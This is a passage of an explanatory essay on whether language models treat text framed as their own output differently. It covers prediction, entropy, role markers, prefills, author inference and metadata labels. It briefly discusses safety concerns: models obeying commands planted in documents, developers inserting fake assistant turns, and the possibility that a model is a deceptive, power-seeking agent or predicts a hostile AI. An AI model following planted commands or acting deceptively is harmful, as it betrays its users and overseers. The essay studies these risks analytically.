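# Whether language models predict text differently when it is framed as their own output

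## How a chat model reads and continues text, and four ways a text can be its own

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. A chatbot's input mixes text from several sources: the user's messages, documents, the output of other AI systems and the chatbot's own earlier replies. Researchers ask whether a model predicts or judges a passage differently when the passage appears to be its own, and whether there would be any reason for such a difference in a system that only predicts text and does it well. This matters in practice because, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, a model that loses track of where a passage came from may follow a command planted in a document as if it were the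 user's request. It also matters for the theoretical question of whether a language model is a predictor of other people's text or an agent with aims.

### Prediction and sampling

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", where an illustrative model gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

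To generate text, a program samples one token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 of coming next. The model conditions on the tokens it has just produced in the same way as on the tokens it was given.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches one. At ordinary temperatures one model can give different replies to the same prompt, so "what the model would say" refers to a distribution over replies.

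### Surprise, entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities recur in the experiments. The table uses the example above and treats the four words as the only possibilities. It adds invented probabilities for the same phrase in a second context, B.

| Next word | Probability in context A | Surprise in A (nats) | Probability in context B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
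| your | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.03 |

A token's surprise is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave it, measured in nats. In context A, the surprise is 0.82 nats if the next token is "all" and 2.53 nats if it is "that".

Entropy is the expected surprise of the next token, which is the average surprise of all possible tokens weighted by their probabilities: H = −Σ p ln p. It is 1.21 nats in context A and 0.69 nats in context B, where the prediction is more confident. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses entropy as its main measure of how a model treats its own text.

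KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. From A to B it is Σ p_A ln(p_A / p_B) = 0.31 nats, and from B to A it is 0.27 nats, so the order matters. KL divergence can show a difference that entropy does not. Swapping the probabilities of "all" and "that" in context A leaves the entropy at 1.21 nats, but the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.61 nats. Li and colleagues use KL divergence to compare a model's predictions for one text in different parts of a conversation.

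Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network to lower its average surprise over a huge body of collected text. That average equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text's true frequencies to the model's probabilities. For example, if the true frequencies are those of context A but the model predicts those of context B, its average surprise is about 1.5 nats per token, while the lowest possible average is 1.2. Training can reduce only the divergence, which reaches zero when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows. A system that achieves this is a faithful predictor. Real models only approximate this match.

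### From a conversation to one string

A language model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for who is speaking. Code called the chat template builds this sequence. It places a special token that opens a turn and the name of the role (usually system, user or assistant) before each message, and a closing token after it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the system message, which holds the developer's instructions, asks for answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" The template then opens an assistant turn and leaves it empty. The model continues from there, in this case with "Oh just 6," until it produces its own closing token.

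When the user then asks, "Are you sure about that?", the input holds the whole conversation, including "Oh just 6." between the markers of an assistant turn. Lambert's template stops with an error if user and assistant turns don't alternate, but it doesn't check who wrote them. A developer could put "Oh just 60." in the same place, and the model would receive it in exactly the same form as a real reply. Text that someone else inserts into the assistant's turn is called a prefill. Researchers also call text on-policy if the model under study generated it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else.

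The role markers are conventions. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how role tags affect the flagging of errors, reports that model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role. A model has to learn what its markers mean. Lambert describes a small exercise that trains a base model, which has only been pretrained, on example conversations. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and stops.

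That exercise is a small example of post-training. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because the text could plausibly be a list of questions. A post-trained model answers that the capital is Paris. Lambert also compares how two large models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

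Developers post-train models on example replies, on human preferences between replies, and on rewards for correct results. Training on example replies measures error the same way as pretraining, but a technique called prompt masking leaves out the system's and user's tokens. In a long conversation, developers train on either every assistant turn or only the last one. The model still computes a probability for each word the user writes, but training no longer corrects those probabilities. G. and Lindsey observe that this breaks the symmetry between the Assistant, the default character that post-training teaches a model to write as, and all the other characters a model can write. Training on preferences and rewards departs further from pretraining because it scores whole replies by how good they are, so the probabilities in the assistant's turn need no longer match the frequency of anything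 in the collected text. If a post-trained model handles the assistant's turn in a special way, the extra training on that turn is therefore always a possible explanation.

### Four senses of "own"

"Oh just 6." can be the model's own sentence in four senses.

| Sense | What makes "Oh just 6." the model's own | What would make it someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The model generated the sentence | A person or another model wrote it |
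| Role | The sentence stands in the assistant's turn | It stands in a user or system message |
| Label | The prompt states, "You wrote: Oh just 6." | The prompt states, "A human wrote: Oh just 6." |
| Future output | The prompt asks what the model would reply to the helicopter question, and its reply would be "Oh just 6." | The prompt asks what another model would reply |

Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a prefill has the assistant's role but did not originate with the model, and a user can copy the model's reply into a new message, which keeps its origin but changes its role. Li and colleagues deliberately study role alone, because a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context. The text they place in the assistant's turn can come from anyone. G. and Lindsey vary origin and role separately. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20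 prompts from itself and four other models, with each answer appearing once in the assistant's turn, once in the user's turn and once with no template.

Origin differs from the other three because nothing in the input marks it. The model's probabilities depend only on the tokens in front of it. If a person typed "Oh just 6." in the same place, the tokens would be identical, and so would every prediction that follows. Origin can therefore affect predictions only through differences in wording between sources, in particular because a model's own text consists largely of tokens to which it gave a high probability. Three words contain almost no evidence of their source, though there may be a good deal in a few paragraphs. An experimenter who wants to measure such an effect needs many texts and has to rule out the possibility that this model's prose is easier for any model to predict.

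Role and label are easier to manipulate, since the experimenter can keep the words fixed and change only what surrounds them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* changes the role tag around a false equation, "5 × 16 = 96", while keeping the equation identical to the byte. A label says in ordinary language who wrote the text. It can be false, and it can contradict the role, as when a user writes that a human typed the assistant's last message. A model could reasonably give such a statement little weight.

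Future output doesn't exist yet, so the experimenter asks the model in one conversation to predict how it would answer a question, then checks the prediction by asking it that question in another. Because the model's replies are sampled, the correct prediction is usually a probability. If the model replies "Oh just 6." in 40 of 100 runs, a perfect prediction gives that reply a probability of about 0.4.

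### Where the question comes from

The question in roughly this form goes back to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a language model as a predictive model of the world that receives its data through a kind of camera, meaning the whole procedure that collects and filters text from the internet. A prompt then serves as evidence that the camera has recorded a certain passage. The model infers what sort of world would have produced that passage and predicts what comes next. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to obtain useful research by prompting a model to predict the work of capable humans. They worried that a strong enough model might infer that the likely author was another AI, possibly a hostile one, and predict that AI's writing instead. On this view, which author the model infers is a safety question.

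Hubinger and colleagues list open problems, which they leave for others to test, about when language models predict other AI systems and when they predict themselves. They ask how outputs change when a model is asked to predict what a language model would say, what "it itself" would say, or what a future superintelligent AI would say. They also ask how well models can tell whether an AI or a human wrote a text, and whether the answer changes if the AI is the model itself. Another question is how a model behaves when told that it is talking to a copy of itself and not to a person. In the terms used above, these are different experiments. Predicting what "it itself" would say concerns future output, telling one's own text from a human's concerns origin, and telling the model that it is talking to a copy puts a label on the other party to the conversation.

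They also said they did not know what a language model is. The possibilities they list include a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator, an agent that minimises its prediction error and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay on GPT-type models, describes the simulator view, in which the model has no aims or identity of its own and continues whatever the text so far implies, including, where the text calls for it, the words of a character who does have aims. As a toy case, Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 short articles, each by a single author who believed one set of propositions, a second set, or both sets together, contradictions included. The model's output as a whole was incoherent, but each article fitted a type of author, with 31% fitting the first, 33% the second, and the remaining 36% only the third. A simple classifier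 could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. For chatbots, *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining produces a large cast of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

The agent picture holds that the model has goals that persist from one context to the next and selects its outputs as actions, for their effects. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training may move a model some way in this direction, from simulating the Assistant to "enacting" it, so that the model treats its words as actions that will shape its own later input. Such a model could use information about which words are its own. But a simulator should also continue a passage differently when it learns who wrote it, if different writers have different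 styles, so this change alone wouldn't show that a model is an agent. Hubinger and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the behavioural markers of agency they list in an appendix, because a pure predictor also scores higher on them when the prompt leads it to predict an agent.

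## When a text predictor should take account of the author

How often a continuation follows a passage depends partly on who is writing. A faithful predictor, whose probabilities match those frequencies, therefore has to take the author into account even when nothing in the input names one. It can do this by treating the author as a hidden variable, meaning something that shapes the text without appearing in it. Let x be the passage so far, y a possible continuation and a a possible author. Then

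P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x)

For each possible author, the formula multiplies the probability that this author wrote x by the probability that this author would continue with y. It then adds up the products. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a language model's prediction in the same way, with the hidden grammar behind an artificial text in place of the author. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it applies to any predictor with consistent probabilities, even if its network contains nothing like a list of authors.

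With a fully trustworthy label, a predictor can use the probability for the named author instead of a weighted average over possible authors. Suppose an AI would use a certain word next with probability 0.02 and a human with probability 0.001. If the passage makes an AI and a human equally likely to be the author, the prediction without a label is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0105, and the label "an AI wrote this" raises it to 0.02. If the passage already gives a probability of 0.9 for an AI, the prediction without a label is 0.0181, so the same label raises it only slightly.

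| Probability of an AI author, from the passage | Prediction without a label | With "an AI wrote this" | With "a human wrote this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0105 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0181 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

If the passage already makes it 90% likely that an AI wrote it, the AI label lowers the surprise at the word by only 0.10 nats, while the human label raises it by 2.9 nats because it contradicts what the passage suggested. However clear the passage is, the word is 20 times as likely under the AI label as under the human label. An experimenter who compares one trusted label with the other can therefore find a large effect where comparing the AI label with no label would show almost none.

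### When a label changes nothing

A true label leaves the prediction where it was, whichever author it names, exactly when the continuation is independent of the author given the text. That means P(y | x, a) is the same for every author who could have written x. (With three or more candidates, a single label can also leave it unchanged by coincidence, if that author's probability happens to equal the average.)

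Nearly any author who has written "Monday, Tuesday," will continue with "Wednesday", but authors differ over longer stretches of prose. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the works of each of eight authors. For all eight, the copy trained on an author predicted that author's unseen text better, on average, than the other copies did. Weaker differences remained when the researchers kept only the function words, such as "the" and "of", or only the content words. Sequences of parts of speech alone did not separate the authors well.

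The passage may also identify the author already, because any habit that makes a label useful shows up in the text. If the word in the example appears once, the odds of an AI author rise by a factor of 20, so even odds become a probability of about 0.95. The next time the word would fit, its predicted probability without a label is 0.0191. If the word doesn't appear where it would fit, the odds fall by only about 2%. A predictor that draws these inferences well should benefit most from a label near the beginning of a text and less as the text goes on.

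Finally, the label may not be credible. A label in a prompt is one more piece of text, and someone may have put it there by mistake or in order to deceive. The predictor should then use it as evidence about the author and average over authors as before:

P(y | x, label) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x, label)

This version assumes that the label is relevant to the continuation only because of what it indicates about the author. Suppose the passage favours an AI author by nine to one, and the label "a human wrote this" is nine times as common on human text as on AI text. The label then makes the odds even, and the prediction falls from 0.0181 to 0.0105, still well above 0.001. If people attach the label to both kinds of text equally often, it should have no effect. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the web addresses and dates that developers can attach to training documents, which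 someone could fake or mislabel. They advise developers to attach only genuine ones during training, so that a model can rely on them.

### Inferring the author from the text

How much a label can add in practice depends on how well models infer the author without it. Andreas trained a network on his toy articles without author labels, and it encoded an estimate of the type of author, P(a | x) in the formula, and used that estimate in its predictions. When he started the network from the average state of articles by the first type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that author.

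Andreas found similar effects in other researchers' work on real text. One involves TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is false. With a standard prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one filled with conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions, so each probably changed the kind of author the model was predicting. Even under the professor's name, 42% of the answers were wrong. Andreas describes such results as narrow slices of what a full model of an author would need.

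Hubinger and colleagues give an informal example of a model's estimate of the author changing as text accumulates. They had a GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI and then complete a statement of who wrote it. The model completed it with "an AI writer". When the statement was placed directly under the title instead of after the article, the model completed it with the name Sophia. Each result is a single sample, and the model's post-training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

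Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that current models identify authors far more reliably. They gave models one document at a time, with no web access and no list of candidate authors. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, no model got more than 35% right. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference.

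The documents in the detection test averaged 751 words. After that much text, the label "an AI wrote this" should usually add little for such a model. Individual people are harder to identify. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but fewer than 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown. A name wouldn't help much with the unknown authors if the predictor has no information about how they write.

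A model's answer to "who wrote this?" is an imperfect guide to the inferences behind its predictions. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models and their post-trained versions on German texts by humans and AIs. Simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of text apart using the models' internal states, but the models' own answers did not separate them and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) likewise reports that a simple classifier needs only 10 to 100 examples to detect the difference from a network's internal states. Neither questioning a model nor training a classifier on its internal states shows whether the model uses that information to predict the next token. To test that, a researcher has to change either the internal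 state, as Andreas did, or the authorship label, and see how the output changes.

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. This is a weak label, because it changes the prior probability of each author without singling one out. If the stated share rises from 50% to 90%, the log-odds of an AI author should rise by ln 9, about 2.2 nats, whatever the text. Base models shifted less than the stated change required, and most post-trained models shifted more. So a model can respond to information about authorship in the right direction but by the wrong amount, even when that information isn't about the model itself.

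### Training with source labels

Most pretraining text has no systematic label of origin, though some developers now add one. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes starting each training document with a readable line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The developers hoped this would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* by putting the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the test scores of an ordinary model while using a third less data. Labels also affected the trained model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no label, 53.6% with the address of 4chan,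 a message board known for offensive content, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site.

Invented addresses can also help. Gao and colleagues made one up for each of their test tasks, which raised the average score of the label-trained model from 56.7% to 57.2% and that of the ordinary model from 55.7% to 55.8%. The differences are small, and each model was trained only once. Wikipedia's address made both models' output less toxic, with a larger effect in the label-trained one. After replacing the addresses with hashes, which are strings of characters with no meaning of their own, the researchers concluded that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A label can therefore carry information about a writer without describing the writer, provided that the model was trained on it alongside that writer's text.

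Finer labels seem to help more than broad ones. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of one trained without them on 100 billion, while broad labels for quality and topic had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable saving from more precise quality scores. Broad labels probably help less because a model can infer a broad category from the first few sentences. *Beyond URLs* also found that the end of a web address often summarises the page, so a model can predict the page's text better by copying words from the address. That gain doesn't depend on who wrote the text, and an author label that hints at the topic could produce the same kind of gain.

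In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether a source label changes a model's answer to a question when it should. For example, "When does the school year start?" has different answers in the United States and Australia. They trained models on news articles, either with or without labels for web address, country and continent. On questions that did not name a place, models given labels in both training and testing were more accurate than models given none in either, by 6.7 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 points at 3 billion. The gain was smaller when the question named the country, as it should be if the question already supplies the information the label would add.

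In the same experiment, the models usually failed to use a label that should have changed their answer. Mukherjee and colleagues paired each question that named no place with a second country where the answer was different. They counted a success when the model preferred the right answer for each country. With the country and continent supplied at test time, the larger model trained with labels succeeded on 24% of pairs, and its counterpart trained without labels succeeded on 21%. When a model predicts the same thing under two author labels, the prediction may be correct because the author makes no difference, or the model may never have learned to use the label.

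Higuchi and colleagues found that label training can also weaken a model's ability to infer the source without a label. They generated strings from 32 artificial grammars and gave some models a label for the grammar on half of the training strings. These models predicted much better when a label was present at test time. Without one, their average surprise was about the same as that of models trained without labels. But an average over many tokens can hide a serious failure to infer the source from a short prompt. Models trained without labels continued a five-token prompt grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for models trained with labels for three of the grammar's five levels and 0% for those trained with labels for all five. With 25-token prompts, all of the models exceeded 80%.

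### What indifference to "me" means

In all these cases, the author matters as evidence about what comes next. A faithful predictor should therefore also take into account when it is the author itself, but only by using what is known about its own writing, as it would for any other author.

This gives a criterion. Suppose model M reads a passage with the credible label "M wrote this". M should predict what an outside predictor N, equally well informed about M, would predict from the same passage and label:

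P_M(y | x, M wrote x) = P_N(y | x, M wrote x)

Suppose AIs in general use the word from the example with probability 0.02, but M uses it with probability 0.03. An outsider familiar with M's writing would predict 0.03 once it had the label. If M also predicts 0.03, it is making an ordinary inference about an author that happens to be M. If M predicts 0.06, knowledge of M's habits doesn't explain the excess, which could come from an error, such as the overreaction that Laubrock measured, or from special treatment of M's own text.

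The criterion allows M to be more confident about its own text. Any predictor given the information that a model wrote a passage at a low temperature should make sharper predictions, whether or not it is the model that wrote the passage. M's predictions could therefore have lower entropy under the label "you wrote this" even if M does not treat its own text differently from anyone else's.

Comparing M's predictions with an outsider's is fair only if the two are equally well informed. If M is a base model, its training text was collected before it existed, so that text may contain plenty of writing by older AI systems but none by M. "M wrote this" may then give it little more information than "an AI wrote this". An outsider that has read thousands of M's replies would make better predictions, and M's failure to match them would show only that M knew less. Post-training can narrow this gap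 by giving the model many examples of the replies it should write.

M may also have an advantage because its own network computes the probabilities from which its replies come. For a fair comparison, an outsider would need equivalent access, such as a copy of the network to run. If M has not yet written the text, its prediction can affect what it writes, which is a separate problem. "You wrote this" and "M wrote this" should lead to the same prediction only if the context makes clear that the model being addressed is M.

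The criterion also applies to roles, since the turn markers in a conversation label who is writing. Users ask short questions, make typing errors and say things like "thanks, that worked", while assistants mostly write explanations in full sentences. A faithful predictor should therefore give different probabilities after the same opening words, depending on whose turn it is. The markers are also credible labels, because most conversations in the training data have the expected kind of writer behind each one. Since the hidden-author formula predicts a difference between turns, only a difference that is larger than an informed outsider would expect, or of another kind, would be evidence of special treatment.

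With roles, it also matters whose continuation is being predicted. If a user pastes M's reply into a message, M is the author of each next word until the quotation ends, and then the user is. Who wrote the quoted passage still matters indirectly after that, because people may respond differently to an AI's text than to a friend's. In the formula, a has to stand for whoever writes y, and information about who wrote x helps only so far as it bears on that writer.

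### Authors and the world around them

Hubinger and colleagues object to the idea that a language model simulates only one author at a time. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a capable predictor also has to model other people, events, the website where a text appears and the process that collected it. The researchers expect a model to represent the author's immediate environment in more detail than distant parts of the world.

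This is a good objection to treating the author as the only hidden variable, but the formula survives it. Let w stand for a whole situation, including the author, the date, the audience and the purpose of the text:

P(y | x) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) · P(w | x)

Grouping the situations by author gives back the original sum. Each P(y | x, a) is an average over the circumstances in which that author might have written the passage.

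Under the larger formula, the label "An AI wrote this" is evidence about the date and the likely publisher as well as the style, and a predictor may revise all of them. A predictor can also use the date to infer the author. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990 and from a computer in 2022, even if the moves were identical. They expect the same to happen with writing, as AI text becomes more common and AI systems produce work that few people could.

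Models vary in how much weight they give such circumstances. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 cited a date from before the era of AI writing in 9.5% of its explanations of why a text was human. But when they changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the strongest models they tested each changed at most four verdicts on whether a human or an AI wrote the prose, and at most four on which came up with the ideas. Rerunning the same prompt changed at least as many. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on the ideas.

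When a text is labelled "M wrote this", what M would write next could depend on the instructions it had received, the software it was running in and whether someone was testing it. The outside predictor therefore needs the same information about M's situation as M has, not just a large sample of its prose. If a developer has told M to answer in the style of a pirate and the outside predictor hasn't seen that instruction, the two should disagree about M's next sentence, even if neither gives M any special standing.

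## When the text to be predicted is the predictor's own

So far, the text has come from a source that the predictor could not influence. When M writes the text, any change in its prediction also changes what it writes, so the prediction can be accurate without matching anything outside the model.

### Calibration on one's own samples

Suppose writers in the data continue a passage with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Call these frequencies p and the model's probabilities q. The model's average surprise on the data, H(p) + KL(p‖q), is lowest when q = p, at 0.673 nats. If the model wrote the text, at temperature 1, q replaces p. The divergence becomes KL(q‖q), which is zero, so the average surprise is H(q).

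| Model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" | Average surprise on the data (nats) | Average surprise on its own samples (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60/40 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 90/10 | 0.984 | 0.325 |
| 99/1 | 1.848 | 0.056 |

A model is calibrated if the words to which it gives a probability of 0.99 turn up 99% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Every model is calibrated on its own samples. Its surprise on them can fall only if it becomes more confident, and confidence in "no" works as well as confidence in "yes". Low entropy on a model's own output is therefore not by itself a prediction error. The 99/1 model predicts its own output without error, even though its predictions of the writers in the data are far off.

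Predicting one's own text is an extreme case of an older problem. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public prediction can come true even though it changes events. If R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows the prediction ŷ, a correct prediction is a fixed point, where ŷ = R(ŷ). Usually only some predictions meet this condition. When a model predicts its own next word, R(ŷ) always equals ŷ, so every prediction is correct and accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another.

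Training on such text does not necessarily reward confidence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes training that fits predictions to observed outcomes from training that also rewards a predictor for influencing those outcomes. Suppose a developer has M write a batch of text at temperature 1 and then trains M on it as if it were ordinary text. The expected update is zero because M's probabilities already match the distribution the batch was sampled from, so M changes only through chance differences between the batch and those probabilities. If the training also rewarded M for how its probabilities affect which words come up, it would push M towards certainty. Pretraining on human text does not include that reward or push M towards certainty.

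A stricter test, which goes back to *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), keeps human text as the standard. It checks whether a model's entropy while generating text matches its average surprisal on human text. A faithful predictor passes because its samples have the same statistics as the human text. But passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful, since the 50/50 model in the table also passes.

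Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, applied this test to base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs from the first 128 tokens. Their surprisal on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while their entropy on their own continuations rose. Larger models did little better than small ones on prose but improved on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally draws a rare token, and the unfamiliar context makes its next predictions less certain. Post-training on instructions lowered entropy but raised surprisal on human text, and in the largest models the entropy became too low.

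A base model at temperature 1 tends to become less certain as its own text grows longer, so a model's own writing is not automatically easy for it to predict. The low entropy of post-trained models on their own replies therefore needs an explanation.

### Inferring a low temperature

One explanation is that developers often lower the sampling temperature, or cut off the least likely tokens, to get better text. The words then no longer come from the model's original probabilities, which are too spread out to match the text it produces.

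Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the more likely one has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692. A predictor that uses the original probabilities on text sampled at temperature 0.5 has an average surprise of 0.636 nats per word, compared with 0.617 for one that adjusts for the temperature.

A faithful predictor can infer the temperature from the text, just as it infers a hidden author. Each time the likelier word appears, the odds that the temperature was 0.5 rather than 1 rise by a factor of 0.692 / 0.6, or about 1.15. After 20 such words in a row, the odds have grown about 17-fold. If they were even at the start, the lower temperature now has a probability of 0.95, and the predicted probability that the next word will be the likelier one has risen from 0.646 to 0.687.

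A run like that is rare at temperature 0.5, where the less likely word still appears about three times in ten. Each appearance lowers the odds by 23%. In typical text made up only of such choices, the same shift in the odds would take about 156 words. Temperatures near zero are much easier to detect, because the likelier word then appears every time. Twenty likelier words in a row favour a temperature near zero over temperature 1 by about 27,000 to one.

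An outside predictor would draw the same inference about M's text. Neither predictor needs a concept of temperature. In some human writing, such as legal boilerplate, the expected word also appears nearly every time, and a predictor has to learn to recognise such sources.

G. and Lindsey found a matching pattern in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. Its entropy fell over a text sampled at a low temperature, rose at a high temperature and stayed roughly level at temperature 1. They attribute this to a mechanism that makes the model more confident after unsurprising tokens, which could be how a network infers the temperature. Repetition could also produce the fall, since a model that samples too confidently tends to repeat itself. The level curve at temperature 1 doesn't quite agree with the rise that Cao and colleagues measured, but it is based on only 20 texts, while Cao and colleagues used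 5,000 per model and type of text.

When an experimenter compares a model's entropy on its own text and on another model's, a difference in the temperatures used to sample the two texts could be mistaken for self-recognition.

### Own words as evidence and as interventions

A model can be perfectly calibrated about which words it will write and still draw a false conclusion about the world from them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor trained on records of the expert gives each box a probability of 0.5, because it doesn't know where the prize is. Once it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly concludes that the prize is there.

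Now the predictor takes the expert's place. It samples "box 1" from its own 50/50 prediction, and these words enter its context. In the records, "box 1" always meant that the prize was in box 1, so the predictor now assigns probability 1 to winning. It would have done the same after sampling "box 2". The sample carries no information about where the prize is, so the correct probability is still 0.5.

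The expert's choice is evidence because the prize's location caused it. The predictor's choice has no such cause. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as an intervention, an event that the system itself brought about, and write it do(a). For a hidden fact θ, an action a and an observed result o, the two ways of updating are:

As evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

As an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

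The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way, but it keeps the result of the action. If the predictor opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can still conclude that the prize is in box 2.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. An expert pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. A system imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. When it treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one of three runs and mostly on wrong arms in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it was pulling mostly the best arm by the end of all three runs.

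Three runs are only an illustration, but we can see why the first method fails by working out the probabilities. Suppose the system pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If arm 3 is the best arm, the probability that an expert pulls it and loses is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If another arm is the best, the probability is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The losing pull therefore doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm if the system treats its own choice as evidence. If it treats the choice as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the odds fall to a third of what they were.

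A language model's actions are the words it writes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, saying that the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees each time, but answers "cheeseburgers" again when the customer repeats the question. Its first guess is still in the context, and the model gives it as much weight as a statement by someone who has read the menu. The error should be small when the context contains plenty of reliable information about the hidden fact, in this case what is on the menu, and large when the context is thin or ambiguous.

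A predictor that only needs to produce text resembling the data should treat its own words as evidence. If it is faithful and samples word by word in this way, it produces whole texts at the same frequencies as in the data. After opening a story in a pirate's voice, it should continue in that voice. In the example of the boxes, if the predictor writes both the choice and the result, its transcripts look exactly like the expert's records. It goes wrong only when a real box supplies the result. Only a system that acts on its own words, rather than just predicting data, therefore needs to distinguish them from other people's.

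An acting system should read "The prize is in box 1" differently depending on whether an informed user wrote it or the system guessed it. This doesn't require the system to give itself any special standing, since an outside predictor told that M had guessed without looking would also keep its probability at 0.5. The original mistake was to assume the hidden author was an expert when the real author was guessing.

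This discount should make a model less sure of the facts it has stated, while the temperature inference makes it more sure of its next words. Both can be correct, because the assistant may have good reason to expect that it will say "cheeseburgers" again and still have no reason to believe that the menu has them. Measuring next-token entropy alone can't separate the two effects.

The input also has to mark which words the model produced. Ortega and colleagues advise using one symbol for a word the model observes and another for the same word when the model produces it, because what follows from them differs. In a chatbot, the marker of the assistant's turn could do this, but it would also mark a prefill, which someone else wrote, as the model's own reply.

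Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model to make this distinction. The model chooses an action, which stays in the record. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the right action would have been, and the model is trained to predict that action. Recordings of experts are not enough, because they leave out what the experts knew. By this argument, post-training on example replies may not fix the problem whenever the writers knew something that the prompt did not contain. Training on rewards is more promising, because the model then learns from the results of its own guesses.

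### Whether feedback turns a predictor into an actor

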